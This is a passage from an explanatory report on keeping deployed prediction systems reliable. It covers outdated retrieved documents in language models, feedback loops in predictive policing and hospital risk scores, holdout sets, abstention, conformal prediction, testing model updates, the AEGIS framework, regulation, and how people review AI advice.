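|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the record than without it. The target database in the Minab case had a similar gap, because the analyst's note about the school was in a separate tool. The warning greatly helped three of the models, but with it GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, up from none. It may be better to run two separate checks, using a lookup for the replacements on record and a model that reads the documents without the record to look for missing ones. People would still have to review the false alarms.

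Another safeguard is to have the model answer with and without the retrieved text and to flag any disagreement. This doubles the number of queries, and most flags will be harmless. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time without retrieved text, 5% of retrieved documents are outdated, and the model follows every current document but only 60% of outdated ones. Over 1,000 questions, the documents correct 190 wrong answers and introduce 24 errors, so only about one flag in nine marks a new error. The check can also miss the ten or so cases where the document is outdated and the model is wrong without it, since the model may have learned the same outdated advice in training. The flag should therefore show the reviewer both answers and the document's date.

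Finally, the search tool can return older authoritative sources along with the newest text. In the heart drug case, this would include the guideline in the prompt. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that a model given evidence on both sides will tend to favour what it learned in training, which is right if the guideline still stands but wrong if the society replaced it after the cut-off. Longer prompts can also reduce accuracy. When Wu and colleagues added four more documents, GPT-4o and Claude Opus followed the false document less often, but their overall accuracy fell.

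Ranking sources by date does not reliably identify which one is in force. Ahmed and colleagues tested a search tool that gave equal weight to similarity and recency, with a small bonus for text that mentioned a replacement. When dates were correct, the tool reduced the share of right answers lost to old documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. When dates were missing, results ranged from 4 points better to slightly worse. When dates were wrong, the tool never selected the current document.

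## Systems that change the data they learn from

New data are harder to weigh when a system's own advice has shaped them. In a feedback loop, the advice changes the data that builders later use to train or test the system. This can happen in three ways:

- The system influences where people look. Inspectors find faults only in the buildings they visit, and the ranking sends them there.
- The advice changes the outcome. A doctor treats a patient after an alert, and the patient survives.
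- The ranking changes what people choose. Listeners mostly play the songs they see near the top of a page.

Testing on held-out data from before the system's release cannot reveal any of these loops. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the loops' effects may appear only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Two equally dangerous districts

Suppose that two of the invented city's districts, East and West, have 200 buildings each, 40 of which have a serious fault at any time. The city makes 50 inspections a month across the two districts. In the first month it splits them evenly, so inspectors should find five faults in each district. By luck they find six in East and four in West.

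From then on, the software divides the inspections in proportion to the faults on record, so East gets 30 and West gets 20. One building in five is faulty in both districts, so inspectors typically find six faults in East and four in West again. After a year the totals are 72 and 48. The first month's gap of two faults, which was due to luck, has grown to 24 and looks like solid evidence that East is more dangerous. If the software instead sends every inspection to the district with more faults on record, the totals after a year are about 116 and 4. The model will also seem accurate, because inspectors keep finding faults where it predicted them.

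Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this loop in software that uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. In their model, an urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day the model draws a ball at random, sends the only officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the model adds another ball of that colour.

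When the two areas have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one area ends up with at least three quarters of the patrols. With five of each, the chance of a split of 70 to 30 or worse is still about one in five. Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets all the patrols, even though it has only 52% of the crime.

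Crimes reported by residents weaken the feedback loop in predictive policing because they don't depend on where police patrol. In a test based on estimated drug use in two areas of Oakland, California, the area with more drug use should have received 56.7% of patrols. When the system learned only from crimes that police discovered, it sent every patrol there. Ensign and colleagues' formula gives that area about 60% when discovered and reported crimes have equal weight. This is slightly too high, and the formula assumes that residents' reports reflect the true crime rate in every area.

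The correction discounts each discovery by the chance that the officer was there to make it. If the officer visits one area 90% of the time, the software ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in the other. With the same crime rate λ in both, the software then records discoveries at the rates

0.9 × λ × 0.1 and 0.1 × λ × 0.9

which are equal. In the Oakland test the corrected urn settled close to the true split. The researchers also applied the correction to PredPol, a commercial policing program, whose predictions then fluctuated around the right split but remained noisy. They caution that the correction may fail if discoveries and reports don't reflect true crime rates.

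A system with a feedback loop isn't necessarily worse than what it replaced. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated patrols in Baltimore and found that feedback concentrated the police. Predictive policing was still fairer and more accurate than hotspot policing, the older practice of concentrating patrols where recorded crime is highest. But its bias grew faster in most scenarios, so a short trial could favour a system that later does worse.

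### When a ranking changes what people choose

Suppose a homepage shows two songs, and half the people who notice either song play it. Of 1,000 visitors, 800 notice the song at the top and 200 notice the one further down, so the first gets 400 plays and the second gets 100. A model trained on these play counts will keep the first song at the top. Dividing each song's plays by the share of visitors who noticed it gives 500 for both, which removes the effect of position.

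That calculation cannot show what tastes people would have had without the ranking. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues observe in *Performative Prediction* (2020) that recommendations shape preferences as well as consumption. If months of hearing the first song make listeners fond of it, the model will later correctly predict a preference that it helped to create.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

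Suppose 30% of hospital patients with a certain warning sign die without extra treatment, and a model raises an alert for any risk of 20% or more. Doctors act on 80% of the alerts, and the treatment prevents half the deaths. Of 1,000 patients with the sign, 180 now die instead of 300. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk at 18%, too low for an alert. Doctors stop giving the treatment, and deaths return to 300 until the next retraining restores the alerts.

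*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) simulated such effects with records of 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission. The researchers varied how often doctors followed the models' advice and how well the treatment worked.

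| What the researchers simulated | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospitals use a model that predicts death, then retrain it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospitals use a model that predicts kidney injury, then build one that predicts death | The new model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospitals use both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

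The losses in specificity are measured at a threshold that catches 90% of deaths, so they mean more false alarms for the same number of deaths caught. A model that predicts kidney injury can spoil the data for a model that predicts death, because treatment that protects the kidneys also saves some lives. The records then show patients with dangerous early signs who survived. The ranges are wide because the simulation used different assumptions about doctors and treatments, and hospitals rarely know in advance which assumptions will hold. The simulation is good evidence that retraining can do this damage, but it doesn't show how often the damage occurs.

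Scotland's health service faced this problem when it updated SPARRA, a score that estimates almost every resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Family doctors had been able to see the third version since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues trained the fourth version on records from 2013 to 2018, as described in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (2024). If doctors had used the old score to keep patients with some risk factor out of hospital, that factor would look less dangerous in the new training data, and doctors using the new score might then give patients with that factor less care.

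Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the old and new risk scores, which slightly reduces accuracy. This protects patients whose risk the new score underestimates, but only while the old formula, fitted in 2012, still describes their risk reasonably well.

### Accurate predictions that do harm

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer and uses a model to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

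Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everybody had radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Under the new policy, the figures are 60 and 20. The model's AUROC has risen from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy has widened the difference in survival between the groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would conclude that the model had improved, even though 20 more patients died within six months.

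A falling AUROC can also be a good sign. If doctors start giving high-risk patients a treatment that nobody received before, and it works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and therefore harder to predict.

Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risks, is no safer as a test. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay calibrated after its introduction only if it changes no treatment decisions, or changes them only for patients whom the treatment does not affect. In the warning-sign example, the model predicts a 30% risk of death but 18% of patients die, and the difference is the deaths prevented by using the model. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, but the warning against judging a treatment policy by its predictive accuracy applies much more widely.

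Retraining can entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. The hospital stops giving such patients ECMO, they die, and the retrained model puts their chance at zero. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital's records won't show it because these patients no longer receive the treatment.

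### Does repeated retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle of use and retraining comes to rest. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using it. Each retraining chooses the settings with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on D(θₜ)

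The settings converge to a stable point, where further retraining changes nothing, if

ε < γ/β

- ε (sensitivity) limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the model. The distance is the least average movement that would turn one distribution into the other.
- γ (strong convexity) is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the settings move away from their best values.
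- β (smoothness) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change by one unit.

Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. Suppose that 5% of borrowers would default if their bank charged nothing extra for risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises their interest rate enough to add half a point to the default rate. With squared error as the loss, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.5. A bank that starts by predicting 5% sees 7.5% default, retrains, sees 8.75%, and approaches 10% as it keeps retraining. Its predictions are then accurate, but twice as many people default as would have without the extra charge.

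A stable model can also perform badly on the loss its builders chose. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which retraining converges on the worst model available. The model has one weight θ, every data point z equals εθ, and the loss is γθ²/2 − βθz. The result holds whenever ε lies between γ/2β and γ/β. With γ and β equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.75, each retraining multiplies the weight by 0.75. Starting from 1, the weight falls to 0.75, then 0.56, and approaches 0. The loss in use rises from −0.25 to −0.14, then −0.08, and approaches 0, the highest value possible.

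This case is artificial. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the best one are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how fast the loss can change with the data. The two models are therefore close when the data respond only weakly to the model, provided L is not too large. But Miller and colleagues point out that L is often so large that the bound is useless. They recommend estimating how the data respond to the model and choosing the settings that perform best after that response.

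*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any of the theorem's conditions fails. The hospital's alerts, for example, never settle. A tiny change in the estimated risk can move it across the 20% line and change the treatment of every patient with the warning sign, so no small ε describes the response. The theorem also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, so it does not cover drift from outside causes.

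### Does regular retraining cure drift?

There is good evidence that retraining helps when drift comes from outside the system. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency-department records from 2016 and 2017 and simulated its use over the next six years. Its average AUROC was 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every quarter. But the simulation used past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions and there was no feedback for retraining to amplify.

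Once doctors act on a model's alerts, a drop in its measured accuracy may mean that the model is working. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true performance never changed. When its alerts had raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the apparent share of its alerts that were right was off by about 65%. A hospital that retrained the model in response would be correcting a fault that did not exist. Regular retraining therefore remedies only drift that comes from outside the system, and builders need to know how much of the change their own system caused before they retrain it.

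### Separating the system's effects from the world's

The most direct safeguard is to choose a small share of cases at random, without the model, as in the audits that detect drift. If the city picks five of its 50 monthly inspections at random from the 400 buildings in East and West, every building has at least a 1.25% chance of a visit each month, or about 14% over a year.

In medicine, the equivalent is a holdout set, a group of patients whose doctors do not see the score. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training each new version of the score on such a group. If the group is too small, the new score will be poor, and if it is too large, too many patients go without a score. The paper proves that, with the best group size, the total cost need only grow in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N. A population 1,000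 times larger would then have 100 times the total cost, or a tenth as much per person.

Whether or not they use a holdout, organisations need to log what the system advised and what people did. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* reports that Vaid and colleagues, based on their simulation, recommended tracking every patient whose care a prediction has influenced. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* adds that most proposed remedies depend on this information. The city's log should include each building's chance of a visit at the time of the choice, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

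With those chances on record, the city can use inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each fault found as 1/p faults, where p is the chance that inspectors would visit the building. In the second month of the earlier example, inspectors visited 30 of East's 200 buildings and 20 of West's. If they picked the buildings at random within each district, p was 0.15 in East and 0.10 in West, and the estimated numbers of faulty buildings are

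6 / 0.15 = 40 and 4 / 0.10 = 40

which are both correct. Ensign and colleagues' correction does the same job by discarding records instead of reweighting them.

The weighted estimate becomes unstable when p is small. If each building in West has an independent chance p of a visit, the estimate of 40 has a standard error of about 19 when p is 0.10 and about 63 when p is 0.01. When p is 0.01, each fault found counts as 100, so the estimate for any month is 0, 100, 200 or a higher multiple of 100. Capping the weights at 20 would then make the estimate more stable but lower its average from 40 to 8. If p is zero, weighting cannot correct the estimate. Random visits prevent this by keeping p above a minimum, and pooling a year of these visits keeps the weights down to about 7.

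Hospitals that cannot withhold a score can try to estimate what would have happened without it. Ansari and colleagues' correction starts from the system's effect on the overall death rate, which they estimate from the effect of the treatment and the change in how many patients receive it. The share of alerts that would have been right without the system is then

observed share − (system's effect on the death rate / share of patients with an alert)

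Suppose the 1,000 patients with the warning sign are a tenth of all patients. The alerts lead doctors to treat another 8% of all patients and lower each one's risk by 15 percentage points, so the system lowers the overall death rate by 1.2 points. The corrected share is 18% + 1.2%/0.10, or 30%, which is the true risk without treatment.

In Ansari and colleagues' simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. With real patients, the method works only if the hospital knows the treatment's effect. Estimating that effect from ordinary records means accounting for every reason doctors treat some patients and not others, and no test can confirm that none has been missed. The correction is also unstable when there are few alerts, because it divides by their share.

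Builders can also design the model to account for treatment from the start. A prediction-under-intervention model estimates a patient's risk with and without a given treatment, rather than the risk under the care past patients received. In the radiotherapy example, it could show that patients with fast-growing tumours gain most. Balcarcel and colleagues say that such models ideally need data from randomised trials. Ordinary records may lack the necessary comparison, as they did for the pneumonia patients with asthma.

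### The price of random cases

A fire department loses little by inspecting some buildings at random. If 40% of the buildings that score highest have a serious fault and 20% of randomly chosen ones do, a city that makes five of its monthly inspections random will miss about one fault a month that it would otherwise have found. In the hospital example, about 12 more patients would die if the alert were withheld from 100 patients with the warning sign. A hospital that knew this could not justify withholding alerts to improve next year's model.

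Hospitals usually don't know whether a model's alerts save lives. Until that has been shown, a random comparison may protect patients better than giving every doctor an untested score. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour a cluster-randomised trial, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, get the model, and researchers compare outcomes between the two groups' patients. Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the best test but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. Ansari and colleagues raise a stronger objection to permanent holdouts, in which some patients never get a score. Once doctors rely on the score as part of standard care, those patients may be at risk or receive less than their share of attention.

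*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) notes that an inaccurate score usually does the most harm in the same situations where going without a score is most dangerous. It accepts that a holdout without consent can be defensible if the outcome won't cause immediate serious harm and the patients are not vulnerable. Asking for volunteers avoids some of the ethical problems, but volunteers may differ from other patients, so a score trained on them could harm everyone else. A hospital could also randomise only patients whose scores are close to the alert threshold, where the benefit of an alert is least certain. That would limit the harm, but it would reveal little about patients at much higher risk.

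In security work, random searches often intrude on innocent people, but so do searches guided by a model caught in a runaway feedback loop, and those fall repeatedly on the same neighbourhoods. Random checks are also harder to evade, because an adversary who has learned what the model looks for cannot be sure of avoiding them. An army can apply this to surveillance by having analysts study a few randomly chosen sites along with those its software ranks highest. It can never choose whom to attack at random, so it has to learn about the software's errors from what analysts see before a strike and from honest investigation afterwards.

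## Controls on advice and on model updates

Audits and drift detectors will miss some faults, and people will keep using the system while those faults remain. Builders can still limit the harm by having the software decline cases it is likely to get wrong and by preventing a faulty new version of a model from replacing one that works.

### When the software should decline a case

A system abstains when it gives a case no score and passes it to a person or a simpler rule. It can do this because the case is unlike any in the training data, because an important input is missing, or because the model's probabilities for different outcomes are too close together. For example, the University of Pennsylvania's cancer model could have given no score to patients without recent blood tests instead of rating them as low risk.

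Suppose a model sorts the invented city's 1,000 buildings into those with a serious fault and those without, and gets 84 wrong. It is wrong about 20 of the 50 buildings it is least certain about, 30 of the next 150, 24 of the next 300 and 10 of the remaining 500. The software refers some buildings to a fire officer, who reads the whole file for each and is wrong about 12% of these buildings.

| Buildings referred | Model's errors on the rest | Officer's errors | Total errors | Model's error rate on the rest |
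|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 | 0 | 84 | 8.4% |
| 50 | 64 | 6 | 70 | 6.7% |
| 200 | 34 | 24 | 58 | 4.3% |
| 500 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 2.0% |

Referring the first 50 buildings avoids 14 errors, or one for every 3.6 files the officer reads. Referring another 150 avoids 12 more, or one for every 12.5 files. Referring 300 more adds 12 errors, because the model is better than the officer on those buildings. A referral is worthwhile if

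(model's chance of error − officer's chance of error) × harm of an error > cost of the review

The error rate in the last column keeps falling even when total errors rise, so it is a poor guide to how much a system should abstain. The example also optimistically assumes that the officer does equally well on every file. Like the model, she may have no information about some of the wiring.

The software also needs a fallback for buildings it declines to score. If it leaves them at the bottom of the list, it treats them as safe. The city could instead rank them by a simple rule, such as the time since the last inspection, and reserve some of the month's 50 inspections for them. In Paterson, the model beat the best simple rule by only a modest margin, so the fallback need not perform much worse than the model. The rule should not depend on the input that caused the software to abstain.

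Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, propose a control layer for hospital software that sends uncertain cases back for revision or to a person, and never approves them automatically. It requires more confidence for actions that are hard to reverse, such as a change of medication. They have tested it on past records but not in live care.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a stated rate. Suppose the city's model estimates the probabilities that each building has no fault, a minor fault or a serious fault, and the city will accept sets that omit the right answer 10% of the time.

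1. Inspectors visit 99 randomly chosen buildings that were not in the training data. For each one, the software computes 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what the inspectors found.
2. It sorts these 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose this number is 0.7.
3. For a new building, it lists every answer with a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3.

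A building with probabilities of 60% for a serious fault, 35% for a minor one and 5% for none gets a set of two answers, "serious" and "minor". If new buildings come from the same distribution as the 99, then

P(the set includes the truth) ≥ 90%

This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model will produce larger and less useful sets.

The 10% error rate applies to all buildings together. Suppose that 60 out of 100 buildings get a single answer and the other 40 get all three possible answers. A set of all three always includes the correct one, so all ten errors may fall among the 60 single answers, which would give those answers an error rate of 17%. A city that accepts single answers and refers the rest to an officer therefore has to measure the error rate of the single answers separately.

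Drift breaks the guarantee. If scooter batteries cause serious faults in buildings whose records look clean, the model will more often give the truth a probability below 0.3. If it does so for 25% of buildings, the sets will include the truth only 75% of the time, and they may be no larger than before, so nobody will notice. Recalibrating on recent inspections helps. An adaptive version changes the permitted miss rate α after each outcome:

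new α = old α + γ × (0.10 − miss)

A miss counts as 1 and a hit as 0. With γ at 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes the next prediction sets larger, and each hit raises it by 0.001. These adjustments keep the long-run miss rate near 10% even under drift. But the method requires known outcomes, and the miss rate in any one district or month can still be much higher.

### Abstention by language models

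In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested abstention in language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. They used two small open models and nine test sets that differed from the calibration data, for example in subject or in the wording of the options. They aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among the questions a model answered.

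Two of the compared rules used a certified threshold. The software tried thresholds on held-out cases, from strict to permissive, and stopped when it could no longer show with 90% confidence that the error rate was below 10%. One of these rules used the model's highest probability. The other used a risk score that also included the number of options and the gap between the top two. A third rule allowed an answer only when a conformal set contained a single option. Over three training runs, each rule was tested 27 times per model.

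| Model and rule | Questions answered | Error rate among answers | Tests with more than 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, highest probability | 43% | 16.0% | 15 of 27 |
| Smaller model, risk score | 38% | 6.4% | 5 of 27 |
| Smaller model, conformal sets | 54% | 24.5% | 14 of 27 |
| Larger model, highest probability | 56% | 7.7% | 5 of 27 |
| Larger model, risk score | 56% | 4.8% | 3 of 27 |
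| Larger model, conformal sets | 74% | 12.1% | 9 of 27 |

The risk score did best, but it still exceeded the limit in some tests because its certificate covers only cases like those used to set the threshold. The conformal result is partly due to the problem described above, that conformal sets do not guarantee a 10% error rate among single answers.

Abstention can't work where confidence has little relation to accuracy. On bank customers' requests and financial news, 30% to 60% of the answers were wrong even among the 5% in which the smaller model was most confident. An input's distance from familiar ones, used alone, predicted errors barely better than chance. When the researchers removed the correct option, so that every remaining option was wrong, the risk-score rule abstained on only 36% of questions with the smaller model and 17% with the larger one. A simple precaution is to include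 "none of the above" among the options, which the models often chose when nothing else fitted.

A stricter error limit can make a system useless. With the limit at 5%, the full version of the researchers' system answered none of the unfamiliar questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger. Even if a system makes no errors, certifying with 90% confidence that its error rate is below 10% takes 22 answered cases, and certifying that it is below 5% takes 45. Today's leading models are far more capable than the two tested, so the error rates may not apply to them, but certification would require the same number of cases.

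### Comparing a new version with the old one

In shadow mode, a new model scores live cases while decision-makers see only the old model's scores. This exposes problems that tests on stored data can miss, such as a blood test that arrives after the score is due or twice as many alerts as the staff can handle. It cannot show how people will respond to the new scores. It can also make the new model look better than it is. If the old model's alert leads staff to save a patient, that alert counts as a false alarm, while a low risk score from the new model counts as correct.

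Builders should compare the two models case by case as well as on average. Suppose both judge the same 1,000 buildings:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 860 | 40 |
| Old model wrong | 60 | 40 |

The update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. Only the 100 buildings on which one model is right and the other wrong help show which is better. The new model is right on 60 of these, and if the two were equally good, it would be right on 60 or more about 3% of the time. So the new model is probably better overall. But it also makes 40 errors that the old one did not. If 30 of them are in a district where the old model was almost always right, the fire chief may have stopped double-checking the model's scores there, and the update could do more harm than good.

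*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses updates that change a system's answer to the same case without users being able to tell why. What users have learned about when to trust the system may no longer apply. Notices about every change would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose reporting only changes large enough to affect how much users should rely on the system. Builders can also restrict an update so that it keeps the old behaviour where continuity matters, though this sacrifices some accuracy.

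The builders should finalize the acceptance tests before they see the new model's results, or they will be tempted to choose tests that it passes. The tests should set separate limits for each important group of cases, cover past faults and rare events, and include metamorphic tests. Even a simple comparison of old and new outputs can catch many faults. Running the same patients' data through both versions of the software would probably have exposed the untested change to the UK's liver matching lists.

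Saeed and colleagues automated such a test. Their system keeps an update only if it fixes significantly more errors than it introduces on held-out new cases, and if accuracy on older kinds of case falls by no more than five percentage points. With the smaller model, the system did better in every run than methods without such a test, though mainly because it also replayed old cases. With the larger model, it scored 0.4 to 1.4 points lower than those methods. This may be partly because the test used only 80 new cases. If exactly one of the old and new models is right on each of ten cases, the new model must be right on at least eight. The system therefore rejects an update that is right on seven and wrong on three, even though it would raise accuracy on the new cases by five points.

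If each update is allowed a small loss in accuracy, the losses can add up. Five updates that each lowered accuracy on old cases by four percentage points would take it from 90% to 70%. Builders can prevent this by comparing every version with one fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

After these tests, a staged release limits how many people a remaining fault can affect. The city might use the new model in one district for a month before extending it to the others. The first stage has to include enough cases for a rare fault to appear. A fault that affects one case in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing at least once among 100 cases and a 95% chance among 600. Someone also has to recognise the fault, which is difficult when the wrong results look plausible, as the QRISK2 scores did for years.

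Rollback means returning to the old version, which helps only if that version still works. The builders need to keep the old model and the code that prepares its inputs. They also need to record which version produced each score, so that staff can revisit the decisions it influenced. A rollback can also be partial. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a 2026 review, describes trials that would withdraw a model only from a group of patients it seems to harm. Those patients would get standard care while the developers retrain the model.

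### The AEGIS framework

*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for medical AI from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden that combines these controls. The software checks each retrained model on a fixed set of test cases that are never used for training. It then goes through four possible decisions in order and takes the first that applies. The table shows the main conditions in a trial with 11 versions of a sepsis model.

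| Decision on the new version | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 | One version, trained on corrupted records (0.428) |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66 or more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723, or specificity below 0.60 | One version (sensitivity 0.702) |
| Conditional approval, with closer monitoring | Drift score between 0.30 and 0.70 | One version, when data arrived from a second hospital (0.412) |
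| Approve | None of the above | Eight versions |

A separate alarm goes off if the model already in use does badly on new data or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. If AEGIS rejects the new version while the alarm is on, the hospital has no version it can trust, so rollback won't help and the hospital needs a fallback that does not use the model.

The sepsis trial used past records of 20,336 patients and produced all four decisions, two of them with an alarm. The safety floor alone would have caught only the corrupted version. But the researchers had designed the last five rounds to trigger particular responses, so the trial shows that the rules work as written, not that they catch unplanned faults. A better test compared patients from two real hospitals. The drift score crossed the 0.30 threshold for every batch of 500 patients from the second hospital, 11% of batches of 200 and no batch of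 100, with no false alarms. A small hospital might therefore wait months for a warning.

Some of the approvals are questionable. AEGIS sent the version with a sensitivity of 0.702 to clinical review but approved the next one, which had a sensitivity of 0.697. The alarm was on at the time, and the system apparently relaxes the comparison with the first version when the current model seems to be failing. A slightly worse replacement may be better than a failing model, but a single batch of 100 deliberately distorted records was enough to set off the alarm and relax the comparison. The comparison also covered only sensitivity, and AEGIS approved a version whose specificity had fallen from the first version's 0.933 to 0.856, which raises false alarms from 67 to 144 for every 1,000 patients without sepsis.

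In a second trial, a model outlined brain tumours on scans from 2,601 people. Its score measured how closely its outlines overlapped with an expert's, with 1 being a perfect match. AEGIS rejected the last five versions because they scored 0.698 to 0.723 on the fixed test cases, below the released version's 0.742. Four of the five were also tested on newly arrived scans, and all four scored at least 0.90. Whether the rejections were right depends on which kind of scan the hospital will see more of, and a fixed test set can go out of date. The alarm in this trial was too sensitive, since it once went off when the score on a new batch fell from 0.748 to 0.745, a drop well within chance variation.

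Afdideh and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and the thresholds illustrative. The drift score also uses only inputs, so it would miss a change like the one with the scooter batteries.

### What the rules require in late 2026

The FDA had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 medical devices that use machine learning by June 2026. Most are locked, meaning they do not learn after approval. Under guidance from August 2025, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

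The guidance is not binding, and Afdideh and colleagues point out that it does not specify which results should trigger an update or a rollback. They also cite Babic and colleagues' review of 943 adverse events reported to the FDA between 2010 and 2023. Gradual drift doesn't count as an adverse event, so it cannot appear in those reports.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate throughout their use. If a system goes on learning after release, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed into its later inputs. A locked model that the provider retrains every year on the results of its own advice can have the same feedback loop, but this duty less clearly covers it. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, as the Greek news site Newsbeast notes. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the high-risk duties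 to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

When these duties apply, a provider will need a new assessment for any change that affects compliance or the system's purpose, unless it planned for and documented the change in the original assessment. Ferrario and Hatherley object that a permitted change can still alter how users ought to read the scores. Medical devices must also comply with the EU's separate law on such devices, which already requires monitoring but has no equivalent of the American change plans.

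US defence procurement policy has gaps in the same areas. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) follows an imaginary AI project and an ordinary software project through the Pentagon's main route for buying software. The rules supported step-by-step delivery and cybersecurity for both projects, but gave weak or no guidance on managing training data, tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain and dealing with drift. Other Pentagon documents fill some of these gaps, but each programme office has to find and interpret them. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch to the route specifically for AI. They analysed the written policy, and some offices may already do more than it requires.

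### Is the human decision-maker the final safeguard?

People who review a system's advice correct some of its errors and add some of their own. If e is the share of advice that is wrong, d the share of wrong advice that reviewers correct and f the share of right advice that they wrongly reject, the final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose reviewers correct half of the wrong advice and reject 5% of the right advice. Review would then lower a 10% error rate only to 9.5%, and would raise a 5% error rate to about 7.3%. This fits a pattern that Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, calls fairly consistent, in which a person with an aid usually does no better than the better of the two would alone.

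In a 2023 trial, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states would notice biased advice. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes. Some of the advice came from models that were deliberately biased, for example to link old age with pneumonia. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays.

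| Advice | Accuracy compared with 73.0% without advice |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

Biased advice lowered accuracy about four times as much as standard advice raised it. If these effects are additive, a model without heat maps would lower overall accuracy once it was biased in more than about a fifth of cases. The heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, but clinicians mostly failed to recover from the bad advice. The 2.3-point difference in accuracy with the maps could be due to chance, although the trial does not rule out a benefit of up to 7.2 points. The trial also did not allow for clinicians ordering more tests,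 as they could with real patients.

Military training may help people resist bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, they received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change that answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

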